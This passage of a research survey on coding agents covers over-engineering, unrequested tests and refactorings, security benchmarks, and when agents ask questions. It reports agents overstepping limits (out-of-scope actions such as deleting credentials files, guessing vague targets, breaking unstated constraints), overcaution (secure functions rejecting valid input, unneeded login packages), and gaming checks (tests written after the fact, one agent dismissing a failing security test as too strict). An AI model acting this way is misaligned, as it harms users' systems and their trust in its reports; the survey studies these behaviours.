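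Wang and colleagues also found that patches grew longer with newer models, while Goel and colleagues found that most models wrote less code than developers. These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the two groups calculate relative length differently. Wang and colleagues average the ratio of agent lines to developer lines across tasks, so small fixes weigh heavily, while Goel and colleagues divide the agent's total lines by the developer's. Suppose a developer changes 2 lines in one task and 100 in another, and an agent changes 10 and 80. The ratios for the two tasks are 5 and 0.8, which average 2.9, even though the agent changed fewer lines in total (90 against 102). The averaged ratio better reflects the experience of a developer who wanted two lines and received ten. Goel and colleagues also tested newer models in a different harness.

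### Refactorings mixed into fixes

*Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changed 16,881 lines in 89 files when the issue was to remove three lines of dead code. In another project, an agent only had to increase a timeout in an unreliable test, but the developers eventually told it that "defensive coding is not required in test code" and that it should keep its changes to a minimum.

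These cases are not typical. The researchers also examined 3,691 agent patches for 128 issues in Java projects, none of which was mainly a request for refactoring. About 21% of the agents' patches contained a refactoring, compared with 37% of the developers' patches for the same issues. Agents averaged 0.66 refactorings per patch and developers 1.75. In 26% of cases only the developer refactored, and in 11% only the agent did.

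When refactoring, agents most often gave a name to part of a long expression, whereas developers most often moved code into a new function. This fits the complaint that agents duplicate code to keep the diff small. In the CSV export, moving the customer query to a shared place is the kind of refactor developers made more often.

Agents' patches that contained a refactoring were less likely to compile than those that didn't, even after controlling for the task, model and patch size, though they were about as likely to solve the issue. Tian and colleagues built RefUntangle to reduce this risk. It uses a language model to check whether each refactoring is necessary and safe, then removes or repairs those that aren't. The models flagged at least one refactoring as unnecessary or unsafe in 50% to 71% of the patches they assessed.

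RefUntangle raised the share of patches that compiled from 19% to 38%, and 2.8% of the patches that had failed now solved their issue. Some of this gain may come simply from giving a language model a second chance to repair broken code. The agents used older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the 19% compilation rate is a poor guide to how current models perform.

### Whether the unrequested tests are useful

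Most of the extra edits on SWE-bench Verified are tests, so whether those edits are waste depends largely on how good the tests are. Goel and colleagues measured this by planting 1,962 small bugs in the patched code of 271 tasks and checking which tests failed.

| Tests | Planted bugs caught |
|---|---|
| Existing tests in the files that the agent edited | 45.6% |
| Tests that the agent added or changed | 68.1% |
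| The task's own tests, which the agent never saw | 77.1% |

The existing tests are an easy comparison because they predate the code they check. The task's own tests are harder to match because they include tests that developers wrote for this fix. The agents' tests came within nine percentage points of the task's tests and caught 102 bugs that the task's tests missed. A developer who deletes the agents' tests to shorten the diff therefore loses some protection against bugs.

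But catching planted bugs only shows that a test fails when the code changes. If an agent exports all 9,000 customers when the developer wanted 40, its tests may well pass only when all 9,000 are exported. The researchers studied only patches that had solved their task, which largely excluded such misunderstandings.

The timing of the tests is another weakness. In 52% of the patches with tests, the agent wrote all of them after the last needed change to the code. At that point it is easy to write tests that merely describe what the code already does. The usual evidence that a test detects the original bug is that it fails before the fix and passes afterwards, and the logs showed this for only 8.7% of the patches with tests.

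Tests can also make unneeded code harder to remove. In patches that contained both tests and unneeded code, 38% of the test blocks referred to names that appeared only in the unneeded code. A developer who deletes an unneeded exporter interface, for example, would also have to find and delete its tests.

Many of these tests would be justified, since established open-source projects often require tests with each fix. But GPT-6 Astra edited test files in all 400 of its successful patches, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 45 of 367. Both worked on the same set of projects, so at least one of them was probably following its own habit more than the projects' conventions.

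### What maintainers would merge

A project's maintainers ultimately decide whether a patch is acceptable. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers review 296 agent patches for three of the SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) without telling them which patches came from agents. The maintainers would have declined to merge about half of the agent patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict or inconsistent their judgements were.

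For the adjustment, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, so METR treats 68% as the highest realistic score. A model whose patches they accept 34% of the time therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%. The maintainers rejected nearly a third of the changes their own projects had accepted, which also shows how much opinions differ about good code.

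The maintainers could reject a patch for failing to solve the problem, breaking other code, or poor quality, which covered verbose code and departures from the project's standards. METR does not report how many rejections concerned surplus code, so the results can't show how often over-engineering alone makes a passing patch unacceptable. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than Anthropic's models, and in the planted-bug experiment it also rewrote far more code than most of them did.

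METR made the review easier on the agents by deleting leftover debugging files from the patches and asking the maintainers to ignore their usual requirements for tests. But the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch. METR expects better prompts could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rejection rate may be quite different for current agents.

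### Asking for smaller patches

Explicit instructions to keep the patch small seem to have little effect in whole repositories. Among the 28 systems Luo and colleagues compared, those with such an instruction changed 209% more lines than developers did, and those without one changed 191% more.

This is weaker evidence against such prompts than it looks, because the systems differ in many other ways and a team whose agent writes long patches has the most reason to add the instruction. When Zhu and colleagues changed only the prompt in their experiment on short functions, the excess fell by a third. Nobody has shown that the same wording fails in a whole repository when only the prompt changes.

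Patch size was more clearly linked to other features of the systems. Systems that repeatedly revised their patches changed 406% more lines than developers did, compared with 96% more for those that did not. The 12 systems that solved the most tasks also wrote larger patches than the 12 that solved the fewest. Luo and colleagues conclude that it is better to let a capable agent find a fix first and then shorten it.

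Simply asking a model to shorten patches is risky. Claude 4.5 Sonnet made the finished patches from four systems much smaller, but each system then solved 29 to 44 fewer tasks. A tool designed to separate mixed commits often discarded code that the fix depended on, so each system solved 160 to 217 fewer tasks.

Luo and colleagues then trained a smaller model, RECAP, on pairs of long and short patches for the same problem. It cut the average excess from 242% to 4%, and the systems together solved slightly more tasks than before. RECAP repaired 121 patches that had failed but broke 93 that had worked, about 7% of the total. A version that kept the original patch whenever the shorter one failed the tests broke none, but it relied on the benchmark's own tests, which a developer with a new bug report would not have.

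### Removing surplus code afterwards

Goel and colleagues tried methods that use only what is available in ordinary work. In a self-audit, a model is given the finished patch (usually its own), has to justify every change, and drops those it can't. In automatic pruning, a program removes one block at a time and leaves it out if the tests still pass. The researchers judged the results by the stricter check, which counts a block as needed if the developer's patch has the same behaviour.

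| Method | Unneeded blocks it removed | Removed blocks that were unneeded | Patches that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 35.5% | 65.7% | 98.2% |
| Pruning with the agent's own tests | 66.5% | 39.6% | 86.6% |
| Pruning with the agent's and the project's tests | 67.3% | 46.3% | 89.1% |
| Removing only what both self-audit and pruning reject | 27.1% | 67.7% | 98.3% |

The rows cover different sets of patches, so small differences between them mean little. The self-audit is cautious, missing nearly two thirds of the surplus code but breaking only 1.8% of patches. It also shows that models can recognise some of their surplus code when asked, as the agent in the Greenhouse project did when its developer requested a critical review.

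The researchers also cut sessions off when the agent's own tests first passed. This reduced the number of code blocks by only 2%, because the agent had already written nearly all the surplus code.

The 89.1% figure makes pruning look safer than it is, because it includes 1,468 patches that had only one block of code. Pruning never removes a patch's last block, so it could not break these. About a quarter of the other 1,027 patches stopped working. The researchers could not prune most patches in the study, usually because the agent had left no test command that they could run separately.

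Most of the blocks that pruning wrongly removed implement behaviour that neither the project's tests nor the agent's tests cover, which is why pruning could delete the permission check from the CSV export.

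## Security benchmarks and the protections agents leave out

When a request describes only what the software should do, current agents often write code that works but that an attacker can exploit. Many of their patches never had a permission check, so pruning unrequested code could not have removed one. But much of the missing protection needs little or no extra code, and many of the checks agents do add would not stop an attacker, so the evidence does not support a general rule that agents should add more protection unasked.

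### How a security benchmark works

A security benchmark gives a model a programming request that doesn't mention security, then runs functional tests to check that the program works as intended and security tests that attack it. For the CSV export, a functional test would log in as a salesperson, download the file and compare it with the customer list. A security test would request the same file without logging in, and the program would fail if it returned any names.

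A solution has to pass both the functional tests and the security tests, because a program that does nothing would pass the second set. The security tests report a flaw only when an attack succeeds, so they are more likely to miss flaws than to report ones that don't exist.

Early studies examined programs for vulnerabilities without attacking them. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, 89 scenarios built around known weaknesses. They judged about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs vulnerable, using a code scanner and manual inspection. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) recounts this figure.

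*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) used real attacks to test the security of programs written by models. Models had to build 28 small server applications, such as a calculator and a forum, in each of 14 programming frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. The best model produced working programs for 60% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs. Models have improved since then. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports later BaxBench results in which 86.2% of the programs worked and 56.1% both worked and were secure, so attacks succeeded against about a third of the working ones.

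### Results in real projects

BaxBench has models start from scratch, but agents usually work in existing projects. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 features that developers had once written insecurely and later fixed. The researchers went back to the version before each fix, removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again. Claude Sonnet 4 in the SWE-agent harness did best, producing working solutions for 57.0% of the tasks, but solutions that were also secure for only 11.8%.

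One of its insecure solutions checks passwords for Django, a web framework. When an account has no usable password, the agent's function returns immediately. An attacker can use the difference in response time to work out which usernames exist, even though the code looks tidy.

The feature requests didn't mention security, but Zhao and colleagues gave the agents a general reminder to consider it. The 11.8% therefore doesn't quite measure what agents do when nobody mentions security.

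In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested newer models without a reminder. Their benchmark, LSCBench, has 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. Each vulnerability has three tasks, for a total of 450. The agent has to fill in a missing function in one, write missing files in another, and rebuild a larger part of the project in the third. The agents had no internet access and could not ask questions.

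Five of the six models produced working code for 87% to 91% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the most solutions that were both working and secure, at 25.1%, but nearly three quarters of its working solutions were vulnerable. GPT-5.6 Sol was second at 24.7%. Kimi K3 had the most working solutions (91.3%) and the fewest that were also secure (16.4%).

This doesn't mean that three quarters of all agent-written code is vulnerable, because every task comes from a place where human developers had made a mistake, and the researchers favoured the harder cases. Qwen3.8-Max drafted the specifications from the vulnerable versions of the code. This could have steered agents towards the old design, so five security experts reviewed every clause. Qwen3.8-Max was also one of the six models tested, but it finished in the middle. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

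When the experts examined 20 failed runs per model, they found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability, rather than simply leaving out a protection. Larger assignments did not make the code less secure, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 20.0% for single functions to 30.7% for the largest tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents filling a gap in existing code tend to recreate what was there, while agents designing a whole module choose their own checks.

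### Which protections go missing

The table shows how often the six models' solutions to LSCBench tasks were both working and secure, by type of weakness.

| Weakness | What the code has to do | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Stay within the memory that the program has set aside | 34.3% |
| Files and paths | Keep file access inside the permitted folder | 24.3% |
| Injection | Stop a user's text from running as a command | 23.9% |
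| Deserialization | Refuse to build arbitrary objects from uploaded data | 19.0% |
| Access control | Check who may do what | 18.3% |
| Input validation | Reject harmful or oversized input | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | Refuse to fetch from forbidden addresses | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | Withhold data that the user should not see | 0.7% |

The last figure is one success in 144 attempts across only eight vulnerabilities, so the exact rate means little, but the order of the rows is informative. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents secure code as a side effect of writing it well. In one memory task, the agent had to follow a chain of references in an image file, and an attacker could crash the program with an image that contained no references. Five of the six models wrote code that stopped when the list was empty, which careful programmers do in any such loop without needing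 to think about an attacker.

These habits don't help when the protection depends on a policy, such as which files a program may read. In a task from LocalAI, a program for running language models, the agent had to write a function that fetches content from an address, which may point to a file on the server. The real fix allows only files inside the models folder. All six models tested wrote code that can read any file on the server, including the list of user accounts.

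Few owners would want strangers to read the server's account list, even if they never thought to forbid it. An agent might still reasonably reply that nobody told it which folder was permitted. Yao and colleagues' test for unstated requirements would mostly support that reply, since at least half of the models wrote secure solutions for only 101 of the 450 tasks, and no model did for 252. But those results may only show that the models overlook the same requirements.

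The missing permission check in the CSV export is an access control flaw, the kind that ranks first on OWASP's list of web security risks, according to *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026). Such flaws are also hard to find by reading the code. *ABSENTIA* (2026) contrasts them with SQL injection, where a scanner can trace an attacker's text from the input field to the database. A missing permission check leaves nothing to trace, because the error concerns who may see what. In that study, two widely used scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, found none of the 30 known access control flaws. A purpose-built tool that works out the access rules from the rest of the application found 19, but only about half of its warnings were correct.

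### Asking for security in the prompt

Several studies have measured what happens when developers mention security in the request. The reminder in LSCBench was one sentence asking for a secure implementation "free of any plausible vulnerabilities". In the rows marked "Weakness named", the researchers told the model which weaknesses to avoid.

| Benchmark and model | Security instruction | Working | Working and secure |
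|---|---|---|---|
| LSCBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 89.1% | 24.7% |
| | General reminder | 87.6% | 46.2% |
| LSCBench, GLM-5.3 | None | 87.1% | 21.3% |
| | General reminder | 87.6% | 38.2% |
| LSCBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 73.6% | 18.0% |
| | General reminder | 70.4% | 19.1% |
| BaxBench, later results | None | 86.2% | 56.1% |
| | General reminder | 84.7% | 66.1% |
| | Weakness named | 80.9% | 68.6% |
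| SusVibes, Claude Sonnet 4 | General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| | Agent lists the risks first | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| | Weakness named | 55.4% | 15.1% |

Adding one sentence reminding GPT-5.6 Sol to write secure code nearly doubled its secure solutions, with hardly any loss of working ones. The model evidently knew how to prevent many of these vulnerabilities but didn't do so until asked. This is the clearest evidence that agents are insecure by default, rather than unable to write secure code. More than half of its solutions still failed, however. The reminder hardly helped with server-side request forgery or with information exposure, where a general instruction to be secure doesn't help an agent that doesn't know which data to withhold.

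Naming the weakness helps a little more, but the developer must already know what could go wrong. Vero and colleagues call this condition unrealistic and use it only to estimate how much a prompt could achieve. Naming the weakness also reduced the number of working programs on BaxBench more than the other instructions did. On SusVibes, the three instructions led to 22, 27 and 28 secure solutions, which are small differences in absolute terms.

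The middle SusVibes row is the most relevant to over-engineering. Zhao and colleagues gave the agent a list of weakness types and had it choose the relevant ones before writing any code. It chose an average of 7.2 per task, when only about one applied, and still often missed the right one. The agent then worked with all these risks in mind, and the number of working solutions fell from 106 to 93. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it concentrated on security and gave too little attention to ordinary requirements.

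*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes two tasks in which models wrote secure functions that rejected valid input. In the first, a function stores values for the header of a web response, and an attacker can add false header lines by including a line break. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, was given descriptions of possible weaknesses and correctly blocked line breaks. But its function also required the language setting to be a single code such as `en-US`, so it rejected ordinary lists of preferred languages. Checking for line breaks would have been enough. In the second task, a function had to list the contents of a folder, and a model's solution refused every path that started from the top of the file system. This function was safe from attack, but it failed on many valid requests.

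Stronger models may avoid more of these errors. When Al Mamun and Uddin gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 similar descriptions of weaknesses, the share of its solutions that worked rose from 84.7% to 89.6%, and the share that were also secure rose from 81.2% to 86.6%. But giving it examples of vulnerable and repaired code instead cut the share that worked to 72.8%. Security guidance that doesn't fit the task can therefore break a capable model's code too.

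### An export with many checks and no protection

Suppose an agent builds the CSV export like this, in an application where only the sales team may open the customer page:

```python
@app.get("/customers.csv")
def export_customers():
    out = io.StringIO()
    writer = csv.writer(out)
    writer.writerow(["name", "email"])
    try:
        for c in list_customers() or []:
            if c is None:
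                continue
            name = c.name if c.name is not None else ""
            email = c.email if c.email is not None else ""
            writer.writerow([name, email])
    except Exception:
        logger.exception("Customer export failed")
    return Response(out.getvalue(), mimetype="text/csv")
```

The function handles a missing list, customer, name or email address, and it catches any error. But it doesn't check who is making the request, so it sends every customer's details to anyone who can reach its URL. The functional tests will pass, and the number of checks for missing data may reassure a reviewer.

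Like the `try` block in the earlier example, the exception handler also hides database failures, here by delivering a partial file that looks complete.

The secure version needs one more line than the original short function. If the customer page already uses a permission rule, the export can reuse it:

```python
@app.get("/customers.csv")
@require_permission("view_customers")
def export_customers():
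    ...
```

If each salesperson may see only their own customers, the query must also exclude other salespeople's customers. The agent has to find that rule in the existing page or learn it from the developer, because a null check would not reveal it.

The request arrives at what security engineers call a trust boundary, where a person the program has no reason to trust reaches code that will act for that person or return data. The permission check belongs at this boundary. The null checks come later and examine values from the application's own query, which an attacker doesn't control here. This defensive code might occasionally prevent a crash, but it doesn't affect who gets the data.

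The same check can be pointless in one place and essential in another, depending on where the value comes from and what the code does with it. The empty-list check in the image task is ordinary defensive code, but it protects the program because a stranger can supply the image.

Wu and colleagues describe a real run with the same contradiction. Kimi K3 had to write a service that imports settings from an uploaded archive. It wrote its own test script, found that a corrupt archive would appear to import successfully, fixed that, and finished with 33 passing checks. None of the checks used a malicious archive. The service read uploaded files with a function that creates any kind of object a file specifies, so an attacker could write files on the server or make it contact another machine. The service passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests.

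Measures of over-editing would not detect the worst problem in the export. Necessity precision doesn't account for a permission check that the agent never wrote, so a patch could score perfectly and still make the customer list public.

### Whether agents should add more unasked

The benchmark results justify some unrequested additions. The export needs a permission check and the LocalAI function needs a limit on which files it reads, and both require extra code. But the fact that agents write insecure code doesn't mean they should add more code as a general rule.

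Many secure solutions replace a line of code instead of adding one. In an LSCBench task about attaching storage to a server, four models passed the command's arguments as a list, and two assembled them into one line of text for the system's command interpreter. Both approaches passed the functional tests, but an attacker could insert extra commands into the second. For the settings importer, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol read the uploaded files with a safe version of the function, which took no more work than the unsafe one.

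Vero and colleagues compared the length of working programs that resisted their attacks with that of working programs for the same task that did not, and found that security added only 5.9% on average. The increase depends on the task. A calculator can run the user's input directly as code, which is short but dangerous, and a safe version was 15.1% longer. These figures come from early 2025 models, but they give little reason to expect secure code to be much longer.

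Taking more steps doesn't reliably make solutions more secure either. Fable 5 took the fewest steps per task on LSCBench and produced the highest number of secure solutions, while three models that took about twice as many steps produced fewer. Attention to the right weakness seems to matter more. *SecureVibe* (2026) found that the security of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions correlated moderately with writing a protection against the specific weakness the task checked for (0.47) and weakly with testing that protection (0.20).

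No published study seems to have measured both unneeded code and exploitable vulnerabilities in the same patches, so it is unknown whether agents that over-engineer more are also less secure, or whether removing the unneeded code would make their patches safer. Two studies come close, but both count scanner warnings instead of successful attacks.

*CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 185 short Python tasks, with and without an instruction to prioritise security and validate all inputs. The instruction made every model's programs longer and more complex. On the tasks that all the models solved both ways, Claude Sonnet 5's programs grew from an average of 18.0 lines to 35.9. Scanner warnings did not fall consistently. Perhaps few of the tasks contained anything for a scanner to find, so the study is better evidence of the instruction's effect on length and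 complexity than of its effect on security.

The second, by Andročec, is closer to ordinary work. Claude Code and Codex each built 100 web applications twice, once from a plain specification and once with a paragraph of mandatory security requirements, such as password hashing, secure login cookies and access control. With the requirements, security scanners gave about a third fewer warnings, mostly because the agents added security settings they had otherwise left out. Serious warnings about the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54.

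The security paragraph also roughly doubled the number of outside packages the applications relied on, and serious warnings about known flaws in those packages rose from 198 to 344. Of 38 applications whose specifications mentioned no users or accounts, 36 included a package for logins or sessions when the agent had the security paragraph. One specification in the study, for example, describes a page that greets visitors by the name they type in, so there are no passwords to hash. The agents treated the list of protections as a list of features to build, though some of this was habit, since 17 of the 38 applications included such a package even without the paragraph.

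Andročec's results do not show that the paragraph did more harm than good. Warnings per package did not increase, and a flaw in a package may never affect the application that uses it. Most of the extra warnings came from particular packages, and some applications met the same requirements with alternatives that had no serious warnings. Andročec recommends matching the requirements to the application's actual risks and naming the packages to use. For the CSV export, that means asking for the customer page's permission rule instead of best practice in general.

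### Whether rules against over-engineering suppress protection

A rule that forbids unrequested behaviour could also discourage agents from adding the permission check. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by giving agents the same tasks with and without such a rule and then attacking the code they write. The LSCBench results don't show whether this happens, because Wu and colleagues ran each harness only with its default instructions.

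Kimi K3's failures suggest that the risk is real. Experts who read its runs found that it treated the specification as complete and did only what it spelled out. When its own tests revealed a security problem, it sometimes dismissed the test as too strict. Many developers would welcome an agent that follows instructions this closely, but Kimi K3 produced the fewest secure solutions of the six models. One model is still weak evidence, since Kimi K3 may have less security knowledge than the others.

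Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested a related instruction, to follow the project's existing style. They first measured how much agents copy existing code without being told to. In 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects, the agent had to rewrite a missing piece of code while similar code elsewhere in the project either had or lacked the right safety check. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91.0% of attempts when the similar code was secure and 42.0% when it was not. The gap averaged 35.4 percentage points across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

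The effect was much smaller when the agent built a new web application next to unrelated ones. Insecure neighbours lowered the share of working and secure programs by 3.4 points on average. Telling agents to follow the existing structure and style increased the loss, which doubled from 4.5 to 9.0 points for GLM 5.3. The same instruction also increased the benefit of secure neighbours, so whether it helps depends on how secure the existing code is. An agent that matches the surrounding code will probably protect the CSV export if the application's other exports check permissions, and may well leave it unprotected if they don't.

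Warning agents not to copy bugs brought Opus 5 back to the level it reached with no neighbouring code, but it had no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol and reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code. Like the instruction to leave fixed code alone, the warning changed how much the agents relied on existing code without making them much better at judging it.

When Sun and colleagues had the agents review the agents' own vulnerable code, they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. This suggests that the agents are able to provide much of the protection they leave out. All of the code was vulnerable, so the figure doesn't show how often the agents would flag safe code.

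Restraint and security conflict less if the rule specifies where checks belong. Claude Code's earlier instruction to check data only where it enters the system rules out the null checks in the export but allows checks on what users send. It doesn't clearly cover permissions, though, because a request for the customer list can contain valid data even if the person sending it isn't allowed to see the list. A project could add that every new address must enforce the same permissions as the page whose data it returns. An agent could then follow both rules by adding one line, the permission check, to the short export function.

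## Experiments on asking, flagging and deciding silently

An agent can usually copy the permission rule for the CSV export from the existing customer page, but it may find nothing in the code about whether the company needs an audit log of who downloaded the list. It then has four ways to handle the choice.

| Policy | The agent's message | The patch |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | "Should the export record who downloads the list and when? I'll start once you've answered." | Nothing yet |
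| Act and report | "The export works. I also added a log of who downloads the list. If you don't want it, delete `log_export()` and the line that calls it." | Export and log |
| Leave it out and report | "The export works. It keeps no record of who downloads the list. I can add one if you need it." | Export only |
| Decide silently | "The export works." | Export, with or without the log |

The outcomes differ most when the developer doesn't read the agent's message. If the agent asked first, it is still waiting for an answer. If it added a log and reported doing so, the software has a log that nobody knows about. If it left the log out, the software is losing records that nobody can recreate later.

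Researchers have studied asking much more than reporting. Most of their experiments use requests that omit facts the agent needs, which is a different problem from an unstated preference.

### Whether agents notice missing information

Every policy except the silent one requires the agent to notice that there is something to decide. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents notice in *Ambig-SWE*, using the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. They had GPT-4o shorten each report, removing details such as error messages and code samples. They gave agents either the full or the shortened version and recorded whether the agent asked anything in its first three turns. One prompt said the agent could ask if something was unclear, and another said that asking was critical to success.

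| Model | Asked about shortened reports (may ask) | Asked about full reports (may ask) | Asked about shortened reports (asking is critical) | Asked about full reports (asking is critical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

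The stronger prompt made Claude Sonnet 4 better at telling shortened reports from full ones. Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed fewer gaps but asked more needless questions, while Llama asked almost every time, whether or not anything was missing. Without any prompt about questions, the models hardly ever asked. The test was easy because the shortened reports looked very different from the full ones.

Newer models also vary widely in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) covers 100 sessions per model on office tasks with incomplete instructions, where the model had a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 asked, their first question came on average about halfway through the work. An agent that asks about the audit log at that point may already have built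 the export around its own guess.

*CONTRA* (2026) reports that agents often miss necessary questions when they decide for themselves whether to ask. Its agents, built on GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and two other models, did better when they first looked for many possible questions and then filtered out the unnecessary ones.

### What agents gain by asking

In another experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agents to ask about the shortened reports. A second language model played the user and answered only from the full report, or said that it didn't have the information. Agents fixed up to 74% more bugs when they asked. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports.

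Llama asked the fewest questions, 2.6 per task, and Qwen 3 Coder asked the most, 6.0. The Claude Sonnet models asked about four, usually after reading the code, and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Qwen and an older DeepSeek model asked straight away, partly about details they could have found in the code. For the CSV export, a good agent would look for an existing audit log before asking whether the company wants one.

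*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) examined which questions are worth asking. One model wrote questions about a shortened bug report, a simulated user answered them, and a separate agent then tried to fix the bug. The table gives results for 250 reports.

| Source of the questions | Questions per report | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
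| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| Small model trained to ask | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Agent given the full report instead | – | 41.6% |

The small model's lead over GPT-5 is three bugs, which could easily be chance, but it needed 41% fewer questions. Its training rewarded relevant questions that a user could answer and that did not ask for information already in the report. For example, a user can answer "Which Python version?", but most users can't answer "What is the middleware execution order?" because they have never seen it.

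When the researchers dropped the reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. They conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent's work. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, and the agent fixed 29.6% of the bugs with GPT-5 nano's questions, which were also 34% answerable.

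Whether the developer can answer the question would still matter for the audit log. A developer can probably say who uses the customer page, but may have to ask a lawyer whether the law requires a record of downloads. The simulated users also answered at once and never lost their train of thought, so these experiments measure the benefit of asking but leave out most of the delay and disruption.

### Rules that nobody stated

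An agent that lacks an error message may be unable to fix the bug, which gives it a reason to ask. But it can finish a CSV export without knowing whether the company needs an audit log. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these situations directly by removing or blurring the goal, the context or the constraints in each of 48 tasks. In one task, the agent had to set up access to a folder without opening certain protected credentials. The study tested five models in four harnesses, with 20,160 runs in total.

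| Missing from the request | Finished the work | Respected the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the constraints were left unstated, agents finished as often as before and almost always broke them. The experiment's design partly explains this result, because an agent can hardly obey a rule that nobody stated, and the researchers had supplied tools that made breaking it convenient. It is debatable whether using those tools counts as a violation if nobody has forbidden it.

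Agents rarely asked questions when a request left out constraints. Huang and colleagues did not answer the agents' questions, but estimated the value of asking by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete request. This raised the success rate by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 points when constraints were missing. The small gain implies that agents asked in roughly 4% of the runs with missing constraints. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, so this weakness is not confined to old models.

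### Guessing the target of an operation

Agents also tend to go ahead when a wrong guess could do immediate damage. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, wrote 69 operations tasks, such as deleting old branches, undoing a release and silencing an alert. Each task had 32 wordings, which varied in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified the target, and how much harm a mistake could cause. Five combinations of model and harness carried out the 2,208 requests in a simulated environment, without asking for approval of individual actions.

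The agent changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, depending on the combination. Among the runs in which it acted, the share was 55.8% to 67.8%.

When agents acted on an instruction that named an exact target, they did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time. This fell to 8.6% when the target was vague, such as "the old one" where several objects fit. Much of the drop is unavoidable, since a guess among several objects will often be wrong. The agents could have declined to guess, but they acted in 59.5% of the runs with the vaguest targets, compared with 70.9% of those with exact ones. They acted almost as often when the potential for damage was high (64.0% of runs) as when it was low (65.5%).

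Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 44.5% of its runs in Claude Code, while DeepSeek V4 asked in 1.7%. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but not consistently more often as the intended action became less clear. Ji and colleagues suggest that when the target is vague, the agent can see the candidates, so the obvious question is which one the user means. If they are right, agents will rarely ask about an audit log, since it isn't one of several options they can see in the project.

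The harness also affects how often a model asks. The same small OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing what it would do. Ji and colleagues think this may be because Codex provides a specific tool for asking the user, though they didn't test that separately.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents took out-of-scope actions on ordinary requests such as tidying a folder. They did so in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, and in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which were more permissive. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 1.1% in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. The harnesses differ in other ways too, so asking before continuing may not explain the whole gap.

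These were actions such as deleting a credentials file, not design choices. A harness can stop a deletion command and pause for approval, but an agent adds an exporter interface through the same kind of file edit as the export itself. So the comparison doesn't show that an ask-to-continue harness would reduce over-engineering.

### A choice between two designs

A small scope-discipline test from 2026 involved something closer to a design choice. The agent had to add an "expedite" priority to a program with two queues, one for returns and one for the warehouse. Both queues used the same code to interpret priorities. The agent could change only the returns queue or the shared code, and either patch would be small.

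In one version of the task, the ticket and the project's policy limited the new priority to returns. In another, they approved it for the whole program. When they stated the boundary in one of these ways, agents took the required route in all 12 runs.

A third version left the boundary undefined and required agents to ask one question and stop. They did this in five of nine runs. In the other four they silently changed the code, twice in the returns queue and twice in the shared code. All four patches passed every test, but the tests checked only that existing priorities still worked, because the author had deliberately given the task no correct answer.

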